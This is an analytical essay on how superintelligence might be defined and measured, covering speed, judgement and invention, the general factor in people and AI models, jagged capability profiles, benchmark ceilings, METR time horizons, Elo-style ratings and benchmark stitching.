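The joint definition requires fast, good judgements but sets no standard for how good they must be, and which of two minds is faster can depend on that standard. A machine that took as long as the best doctors to diagnose an illness, but was never wrong, would fail if "good" meant only as good as those doctors, because it would be no faster than they are. Most people would probably want the definition to include such a machine.

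### Five test cases

An ordinary person running at 1,000 times normal speed could complete ten years of studying bridges in under four days. The person might then judge in ten minutes whether a bridge is safe, while an engineer would take a week. This counts as fast good judgement, at least about bridges. The extra speed doesn't help with questions that an ordinary person would get wrong even after ten years of study.

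Whether the same person has a great capacity for invention depends on what "capacity" means. Suppose an ordinary person has one idea worth patenting every 20 years, while the most prolific inventor alive has ten a year. At 1,000 times the speed, the ordinary person would have 50 a year, five times as many as the inventor. But all 50 might be minor improvements, such as better tin openers. If capacity means being able to have ideas that almost nobody could have, the extra speed might not be enough.

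The joint definition excludes an inventor of genius who needs a century for everything, because someone that slow can't give advice about a flood expected tomorrow. Suppose the inventor's first idea is a vaccine against every strain of flu. If other researchers would have found it in 60 years, nobody needed the inventor. But if they would have taken 1,000 years, the inventor was ten times faster than everyone else put together, and the exclusion seems wrong.

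A prover that solves only the problems people give it resembles the AI systems that settled famous conjectures in 2026. Its methods can be very inventive, but it hasn't shown good judgement, because it doesn't choose which problems matter and a proof checker can verify its answers. This may be a smaller limitation than it looks, since someone could ask the prover to choose what to work on next. If it chose well, that would show that it had good judgement but had lacked the initiative to use it unprompted.

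A forecaster could be accurate, well calibrated and fast, but never propose anything new. It would have good judgement about facts but no inventive thought. Someone could still turn it into an inventor by giving it ideas to judge. Suppose one molecule in a million would cure a disease. A simple program could list a million molecules, and if the forecaster took one second to judge each, it would finish in less than 12 days.

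Good judgement can replace inventive thought only when the list of options is short enough to evaluate. A protein made of 100 amino acids, each one of the 20 common types, can be built in about 10^130 ways, so a forecaster searching for a useful one would need to start with a good idea of where to look. Invention also requires some judgement, because a mind that couldn't tell useful ideas from useless ones would produce mostly rubbish.

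A large research institute invents more than any individual could. Its judgements are no faster than those of its best members, and they may be much slower if a committee has to meet first. The institute therefore fails the speed requirement, which is a clearer reason not to count it as a superintelligence than Bostrom's claim that an organisation is not an intellect.

| Case | Fast good judgement | Inventive thought |
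|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, 1,000 times faster | Where an ordinary person would get there eventually | Many ideas, perhaps no very hard ones |
| Genius who needs a century | No | Yes, but rarely |
| Prover that solves only set problems | Not shown | Yes, in its methods |
| Forecaster that proposes nothing new | Yes, about facts | No |
| Large research institute | No faster than its best members | More than any individual |

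Good judgement and inventive thought both seem necessary for a mind far above people in general. It couldn't do research without invention, and it would depend on people to decide what to do with its ideas if it lacked judgement. Great speed isn't strictly necessary, as the slow inventor shows, but it matters more for a machine that has to react to events or outmanoeuvre an opponent.

### What the joint definition leaves out

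The two criteria together are not sufficient for superintelligence, because they don't require breadth. AlphaGo judged Go positions better than the best players within the time limits of a match, and its Move 37 was inventive, but it could only play Go. A defender of the definition could require fast judgement and invention in virtually all domains, but then someone has to list the domains.

The definition also leaves out social skill. A mind might judge and invent brilliantly and still be unable to calm a frightened patient or persuade a committee. Recent papers differ on how good AI is at social tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists understanding people's minds and feelings among the things current models do poorly. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems in eight areas, and social cognition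 is among the strongest. The results may differ partly because answering test questions about people is easier than dealing with them.

The joint definition doesn't mention learning either. The research group Epoch AI has models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly to see whether they improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July little evidence so far of models learning from experience. One could argue that good judgement includes learning, since someone who keeps making the same mistake has poor judgement. But a machine could start with so much knowledge that it rarely made a mistake to learn from.

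A recent model shows that AI can be fast and inventive without having equally good judgement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick adds that it can be hard to tell a failure of taste from a difference in taste, or from a vague request.

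### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

All of this assumes that someone can judge a whole mind by combining assessments of its abilities. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation questioned this in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a 1960 paper that reached a wider audience in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*. He compared intelligence with transport, which people can measure in many ways. A cargo ship, for example, carries far more than a bicycle but is useless for getting to the shops, so it would be odd to ask which is better at transport overall.

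Kevin Kelly had already argued that fast thinking can't replace slow experiments. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, Kelly (2017) raises a similar objection. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

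The three qualities in the joint definition show the problem. Suppose two systems have the following scores out of 10.

| System | Speed | Judgement | Invention | Average | Average if judgement counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.33 | 5.75 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6.00 | 6.50 |

System A ranks first if all three qualities count equally, but B ranks first once judgement counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others. Nothing about the two systems determines the right weight. Someone might care most about speed when choosing an air traffic controller but not when choosing a judge.

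The scores may also show only the order of the systems, not how far apart they are. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that psychologists had assigned numbers to intelligence without first showing that it comes in amounts. Brock compares an IQ score with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Topaz, corundum and diamond are one step apart on the scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. If judgement scores work like this, B's 8 might just as well be a 12. B would then win on equal weights, by 7.33 to 6.33, even though the two systems' ranking on each quality would not have changed.

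Each column may also combine several abilities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) compares models on general and scientific creativity because a model that does well at one may do less well at the other.

### A system that is better at everything

Weights affect which of two systems ranks higher only when each is better at something. A system C that scored 10 for speed, 9 for judgement and 8 for invention would beat both A and B however the scales were weighted or stretched, because it would come first on all three. "Smarter than humans" is therefore clear when a machine beats people on every dimension, even if nobody can say whether a squirrel is smarter than a parrot. Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence mostly works this way, since it involves a separate comparison in each domain.

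Kelly doubts that anyone could build such a machine because engineering requires trade-offs: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He notes that machines as a class surpass people at every physical task, but no single machine does. This is a good reason to expect specialised machines to beat general ones of the same size and cost. But a superintelligence has to beat people, not the best specialised machine in every field. A modern phone takes worse photos than a professional camera, yet it outperforms many of the cheap cameras, calculators and music players of 1990.

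Kelly also wonders whether human intelligence might already be at the maximum, since physical quantities such as temperature and speed have limits. A limit on intelligence would rule out superintelligence only if it were close to the human level, and in chess it clearly isn't.

The harder problem is that it could be very rare for one system to be better than another at everything. Suppose two systems are equally good on average and their abilities vary independently, like coin tosses. The chance that one of them beats the other on all three of three dimensions is 1 in 4. On all 20 of 20 dimensions, it is 1 in 524,288.

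Beating people at everything also shows only that a machine is better, not that it is far better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point about AI tests by comparing them with attempts to measure footballers. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no natural unit for comparing the two gaps. So beating people at everything justifies the word "above" in the definition of superintelligence, but "far above" still needs a scale for each ability or some other test, such as the number of experts a machine can beat.

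### The general factor in people and AI

People's abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this.

Psychologists look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this sum usually captures 40–60% of the variance, which leaves about half unexplained. Nobody has to choose the weights by taste, although they still depend on which tests are included.

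The factor may be only a summary of correlated test scores. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars and long holidays, but "general wealth" doesn't cause these things the way a single mental power is supposed to cause good test scores. Krakauer notes that several theories accept the correlations but deny that one underlying ability produces them. For example, different tests might draw on overlapping skills, or skills might help one another develop.

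Researchers find an even stronger general factor among AI models. Krakauer found that it explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also found a general factor in 156 models' scores on ten tests. The number of factors varies, however. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

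Part of this strength comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Newer AI models are likewise better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as companies specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so the fall could easily be a coincidence. The data also end in December 2025, so they exclude the models that made most of the discoveries described earlier.

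Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why the scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all the tests, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The scores could look much the same in both worlds.

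Epoch AI found one general dimension that explains about half the variance, plus a much weaker one that mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models of the time. These models were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and the models' skill hadn't fully carried over to mathematics. In a contingent world, a future machine could be far better than people at everything its developers had worked on but ordinary at whatever they had neglected.

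None of this shows that speed, good judgement and inventive thought rise together. The tests in Krakauer's main analysis mostly have known answers, so they measure neither judgement about aims nor the inventing of ideas that are new to everyone.

### Jagged profiles

A strong general factor among AI models doesn't show that people and AI models belong on the same scale. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models a memory game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record. The models had a full record from the start, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared only as pictures. GPT-5 averaged 0.631 on the picture version and 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures.

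People averaged about 81% on puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes and 43% on a version made of letters, though only nine people took the letter version. Models generally showed the reverse, doing better with text than with pictures. A test of pattern completion could therefore also put either people or models ahead, depending on whether it used pictures or letters.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes similar surprises within a single kind of task. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. All the models in a 2025 study did substantially worse when the problem included the irrelevant fact that five of Sunday's kiwis were small. A person who can solve the original can usually solve this version too. Today's models have largely stopped making such simple errors, and Mollick finds the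 remaining gaps mostly in taste and judgement.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model is compared with people. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z values across all the tasks. In an example with two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 above human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, with scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and less jagged, with an index of 0.91.

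A system would score 0 if it were equally far above people at every task, or equally far below them, because the index measures only how much its performance varies across tasks. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping each z value, for example at 3. A system that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 at another would then count as perfectly smooth. The cap is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it hides most of the differences that would matter between superintelligences.

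The study of workplace tasks helps explain how a strong general factor and jagged profiles can coexist. It found that AI systems' profiles have broadly the same shape and differ mainly in level. All of the systems were relatively good at language and relatively bad at planning actions. If every AI system has similar strengths and weaknesses, one number can rank them fairly well. That number is much less useful for comparing an AI system with a person, whose strengths and weaknesses differ.

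### Whether the lack of a scale makes the concept useless

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that something can matter before anyone has defined it, and give a forest fire as an example. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they use the word "intelligence" for what a system can do, not how it does it. An AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would change the world even if people decided it wasn't truly intelligent.

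This is a good answer to anyone who argues that superintelligence can't be dangerous because intelligence has no single scale. Transport has no overall score either, but a bus can still injure a pedestrian. That answer doesn't address the narrower objection that claims such as "twice as smart as Einstein" have no clear meaning. Kelly is right about those claims, but we can describe a machine that can outdo people at research, planning and persuasion without them.

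### Three meanings of intelligence in one argument

The lack of a scale causes more trouble for arguments that treat intelligence as a quantity. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify, but still uses it in an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power means the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance means how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort increases in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Starting from 1, it could reach about 22,000 after ten units of time. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might increase too, as the easy improvements run out. If recalcitrance also rose in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would reach only 11 in the same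 time.

Critics find two other meanings of intelligence in Bostrom's argument besides this single quantity. In their reading, he means a broad mix of human abilities when he argues that a superintelligence could master hacking, persuasion and technology, and skill at planning when he argues that it could have almost any goal. They say that no single meaning makes all of his conclusions plausible.

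The charge is fair, but it weakens the argument less than they suggest. A machine with the full range of human abilities would also have the planning skills, so the broad meaning includes the narrow one. As Chalmers argued, the intelligence explosion needs only an ability to design AI that improves itself, and a good enough designer could give its successors other abilities. But each of these steps needs its own evidence, and Bostrom's use of a single word makes it easy to overlook how many steps there are.

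The claim about goals is hardest to defend under the broad meaning. A mind with every human ability could think about morality and question its own aims, so the critics doubt it would keep making paperclips. But people who understand moral philosophy very well don't always act on it, and being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a machine a reason to change it.

Benthall tries to avoid the vagueness by considering only prediction. A machine can make its calculations more accurate or faster, but any given hardware limits both. It can't work out better starting assumptions without evidence, and it can't get new data just by changing its own program. He concludes that self-modification alone is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. His argument is more precise than Bostrom's, but a machine could also buy more chips and run experiments, and the limits might be far above the human level.

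### Superintelligence as better equipment

Another criticism, from 2026, is that the word "superintelligence" describes only better equipment. On this view, faster processors, larger memories and many copies let a machine do more of the same kinds of thinking as people, just as a crane lifts more than a person does. The argument is that there are eight basic ways in which any mind can deal with conflicting demands and limited resources, and that no machine could ever find a ninth.

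Even if this were true, it wouldn't conflict with most definitions of superintelligence. Good and Bostrom require a machine to perform far better than people, but they don't require it to think in a new way. Bostrom's speed superintelligence could differ from a human mind only in speed.

The eight ways of thinking are also very general. They include moving resources around and reinterpreting information, and a dog does both when it gives up on a closed door and tries the window. If dogs and people share the same basic ways of thinking, then they too differ only in equipment and tuning. "Only better equipment" could therefore describe a gap as large as the one between dogs and people, which is the kind of gap Vinge and Bostrom had in mind.

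Under this criticism, anyone who believes in a higher kind of thought has to say why people would call a machine's answer intelligent if the machine couldn't explain it to them even in principle. One reason would be that the answer worked. For example, people could check that a drug cured patients without understanding why. Also, an explanation that is possible in principle might take longer than a human lifetime to follow.

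Intelligence is also hard to separate from equipment. Krakauer argues that testing a modern AI system without its tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down. Most of what people can do that their distant ancestors couldn't, such as algebra, depends on inherited tools and methods. If these count towards human intelligence, better equipment can make a machine more intelligent too.

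## Measuring abilities above the human level

A definition that requires a machine to far exceed human ability is hard to apply without a way to measure the gap. Psychologists and teachers designed most ability tests for people, and these tests tend to stop working at about the level where superintelligence would begin.

### Why tests for people stop working

A school arithmetic test separates children who know their times tables from children who don't, but a good pupil and a professor of mathematics may both get 20 out of 20. This is called a ceiling effect, where a test can't distinguish between test-takers who all score near the maximum. Harder questions raise the ceiling, but models have recently been catching up quickly. Genewein and colleagues list several difficult tests on which models are quickly approaching human level, including FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.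 Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *AI wasn't overhyped* that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic about AI than most.

Near the maximum score, mistakes in a test can affect results more than differences in ability between the test-takers. If 3 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97, while one that makes the same 3 mistakes as the key scores 100.

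Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and count 15 points as one standard deviation. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and that is more than nine times the number of people alive. Nobody could therefore check a machine's IQ score of 200 against real people.

Ability is also hard to measure on tasks that nobody has done. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, and the company's October manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372, about 9%. This was an extraordinary result, but it is hard to say how extraordinary, because examiners usually judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it right, and nobody had solved these problems. An unsolved problem may have defeated brilliant people for a century, or it may have hardly interested anyone.

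Test scores also depend on how accurately the answers are marked. A judge who marks correctly 95% of the time will accept about 94.1% of the answers from a system that is right 99% of the time, and 94.9% from one that is right 99.9% of the time, even though the second system makes a tenth as many mistakes. On 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The problem is worse if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, most doctors in 1840 would have marked down a machine for advising them to wash their hands before delivering a baby.

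### Results that people can check

Some tasks avoid these problems because checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can confirm that a game has ended in checkmate. Lean can check a proof that no mathematician understands. Anyone with a stopwatch can compare two programs that sort the same list, and the fastest program people have written serves as the human score, so nobody has to sit a test. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). A sceptic can confirm such a result by counting the multiplications.

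These measures cover only what somebody thought to test. A machine asked to design the lightest bridge able to carry 40 tonnes might score well with one that would collapse in a strong wind, if the test didn't include wind.

Judgement is mostly hard to check, because people can score a forecast only after the event, and no later event can settle which aims are worth pursuing.

The tasks that are easiest to mark are also the easiest to train on, because a developer can have a model practise many times and reward each right answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. A chart of AI progress can therefore rise quickly partly because it includes tasks that people know how to measure.

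### Scores that end at the human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), the best-known attempt to give AGI a single score, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different tests correlate. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

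Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are more useful for understanding how the score works than for judging where AI stands.

The limit of ten points per ability stops a system from making up for a bad memory with superhuman mathematics. This is sensible in a test for AGI, but it makes the score useless for measuring superintelligence. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that reaches the level of a well-educated adult. A score of 100% would show that a system had no weakness among the ten abilities, but not how far it exceeded the human level in any of them.

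ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's ARC test, also caps scores at human performance. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines 100% as completing every game as efficiently as people do. When it launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1%.

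In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A set-up, or harness, is the software around a model, which controls things like what the model can see, which notes it can keep and which tools it can use. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported, so which company's model comes first depends on which results one compares.

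The right set-up depends on what someone wants to know. A standard set-up gives a fairer comparison between models, though it may suit some better than others. An adapted one better shows what a model can do for people who know how to use it, which matters more to anyone worried about superintelligence. But its designers may have built some of their own understanding of the games into it, in which case part of the score reflects their understanding rather than the model's.

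By either score, ARC-AGI-3 took about eight months to go from nearly impossible for AI to nearly useless for ranking the best systems. Most definitions of superintelligence are about surpassing people, but neither score would show that a system could finish every game in half as many moves as any person.

### Time horizons

METR avoids a fixed maximum by measuring the length of tasks a model can complete instead of the share of questions it gets right. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, or some other chosen level.

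A simple curve of this kind is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls. With a horizon of 8 hours and b equal to 1, a model has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 2 hours, a 50% chance on an 8-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. If the required success rate is 80%, the same model's horizon is therefore 2 hours instead of 8.

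METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

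#### Why the measuring is getting harder

The full title of METR's November post says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a ceiling effect. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Once a model can do nearly all of them, where its curve falls depends on the few tasks it still fails.

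Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where she works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the model would be about level with its predecessor, whose horizon was around five hours. At the upper end, it could do more than a week of a person's work.

Longer tasks would fix this, but a person has to complete a task before its length can be measured, so measuring a year-long task takes a year. In that time, AI's time horizon would grow about tenfold if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR can guess the length instead, and Cotra says that guesses are already more common for long tasks than for short ones.

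Another problem is that METR averages only the times of people who succeed, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If one person finishes a task in 10 hours and three others give up after 20 hours each, the recorded time is 10 hours, although people spent 70 hours to get one success. Accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

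ErnestScribbler also finds that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

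The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gives harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an average tester, so AI would seem to improve more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Even when task times are accurate, equal proportional increases in time don't mean equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the time makes little difference to how hard a task is for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. People who extend a straight line on METR's chart are assuming that later doublings will be about as hard as earlier ones, which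 wasn't true between 3 minutes and 5 hours.

#### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, so measuring one requires people who can do the work. Nobody knows how many hours a skilled mathematician would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because none has done it without AI. As tasks approach the limit of human ability, fewer testers succeed, and the recorded time depends increasingly on the few who do.

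Kinniment and colleagues also compare models directly with skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually match or beat them. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, are useful for measuring ability above the human level because results can keep improving beyond the best human result.

METR has tried to measure judgement too. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, rate as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

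This progress is hard to chart because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR post, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The philosophy task would be even less useful for measuring a superintelligence. If the correct grades come from human experts, a model with better judgement than the experts loses marks whenever it disagrees with them.

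### Scales without a top

Chess players don't need an exam to show who is better. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess that depends only on who beats whom. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the expected score against an opponent is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. When d is 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, that player should score about 91 points.

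| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

Ratings have no maximum, so they can continue above the best human, but measuring a large gap requires opponents of intermediate strength. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The rating formula can't give a finite gap from that result alone, because the winner might be 1,000 points better or 10,000. With intermediate opponents, the gap can be measured in smaller steps and added up. If A is 400 points above B, B is 400 above C and C is 400 above D, then A is 1,200 above D, even if D never wins a game against A.

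That sum assumes that strength works the same way at every level of the ladder. This assumption can fail if a player's style troubles one particular opponent, as rock beats scissors but loses to paper. A game can also have a maximum level of skill, as tic-tac-toe does.

Outside games, somebody has to judge which system did better. Websites that rank chatbots show people two answers to the same question, ask which they prefer and calculate similar ratings from the votes. These ratings can keep rising even if the voters don't get any better at judging. If two systems both give legal advice that is too good for the voters to assess, the voters may prefer the one with the more pleasant manner.

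#### Joining tests together

Benchmark stitching, which Genewein and colleagues credit to Ho and colleagues (2025), rates tests the way the Elo system rates players. It uses the results of models that have taken several of the same tests to place every model and test on one scale. In a simple version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The invented scores below fit this formula if the difficulty is 0 for the easy test and 2.9 for the hard test.

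| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Middle | 95% | 50% | 2.9 |
| Newest | 99.7% | 95% | 5.9 |

On the easy test, the newest model seems barely better than the middle one, and a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference. The hard test shows that the newest model leads the middle one by as much as the middle one leads the oldest. People can take the same tests and be placed on the same scale, so a researcher could measure how many points above them a machine is.

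The scale extends upwards only as long as people keep writing harder tests with reliable answers. Once a model gets everything right, its estimated ability could be any large number, like the rating of a player who beats an opponent 100 games to 0.

Equal distances on the scale may also have unequal consequences. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. For some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would transform the world, and raising the success rate further would matter much less.

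Converting one measure into another adds further uncertainty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's stitched index with those OpenAI and Google found in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By that comparison, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours could do about one hour of real work at OpenAI.

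The gap is too large to ignore, even if some of it comes from the conversion and some from the kind of work that employees give to AI. Test tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear way to tell when they are finished, but much real work has neither.

#### Tests that a computer can generate

The Legg–Hutter measure has no upper limit on task difficulty, but no computer can calculate it. Legg and Veness approximated it by generating short programs at random, treating each one as an environment, and averaging the rewards an agent earns. Their method chooses each bit of a program by coin toss, so every extra bit halves the program's probability, and simple environments come up more often, as the measure requires. A time limit stops programs that would otherwise run forever.

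No human has to write the questions or mark the answers. But most of the sampled environments are simple, so two very capable agents might both score almost perfectly on nearly all of them. Although the measure covers unlimited difficulty in theory, a sample of a few thousand environments could fail to show which agent is more capable.

SuperARC, a newer test that Genewein and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by generating tasks at chosen levels of complexity. It measures how well a system can find the pattern behind some data and predict what comes next. Examiners can keep increasing the complexity, and Genewein and colleagues hope that tests like this could track AI well beyond the human level.

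An examiner can tell when an answer is better than the official one. If a 60-bit program produced a sequence and a machine finds a 40-bit program that produces the same sequence, anyone can run both to check that the outputs match and see that the machine's program is shorter. But a machine that is good at finding patterns in computer-generated data may not be good at running a hospital or choosing a research project.

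### Beating teams of experts

The most direct test of superintelligence would be to give the same tasks to a machine and to the people it has to outperform. Genewein and colleagues accept that this would be completely impractical under their definition of ASI. If each expert cost $100,000 a year, employing 20,000 experts for ten years on a single task would cost $20 billion, and the result would not be known until the end.

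*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sets requirements that testers could at least try to apply. Its name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. The highest level, superintelligence, has six requirements.

| Requirement | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Lead over experts | Beat teams of experts by about two standard errors in every family of tasks |
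| Continued improvement | Show no fall in the return on resources it spends improving itself, in at least 80% of families, and at most a small fall in the rest |
| Coordination, accuracy of beliefs and, for robots, physical skill | Score at least 0.9 out of 1 on each |
| Cost | Score at least 0.9 for good work completed per dollar |
| Innovation | Score at least 0.8 for how often it adds useful tools and improves itself |
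| Overall level | Exceed the AGI level by two steps of a size fixed in advance |

The planned test gives an AI system six families of tasks: finding and combining online services, using websites whose layout keeps changing, running a software project for thirty days, coordinating a team of agents, transferring skills from a simulation to a real robot, and revising itself. The robot tasks are optional.

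This choice assumes that a system's general ability will show in how well it works with software. None of the six families is medicine, law, teaching, mathematics or art, though the paper suggests adding some mixed questions from science and the humanities. Even with those questions, a system that was brilliant at software engineering but bad at dealing with patients could meet the first requirement, whereas most definitions of superintelligence require superiority in nearly all domains.

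Under two of the other requirements, a superintelligence must keep improving itself. A machine that could cure any disease would fail if its makers had stopped it from changing its own program, perhaps for very good reasons. It might also fail if it was already so good that further improvements had become difficult. The scale therefore measures the ability to improve as well as the level a system has reached.

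The sixth requirement brings back the ceiling because the overall score, which combines ten abilities, can't exceed 1. The paper gives an expert team's performance as one possible maximum for each ability. Suppose a system at the AGI level scores 0.90, and each step has to cut the remaining shortfall by a factor of about 2.7, as in one of the paper's examples. Two steps take it to about 0.986. If 1 stands for an expert team, the system is closer to matching the team but still below it. Only the lead over experts measures how far a system surpasses them.

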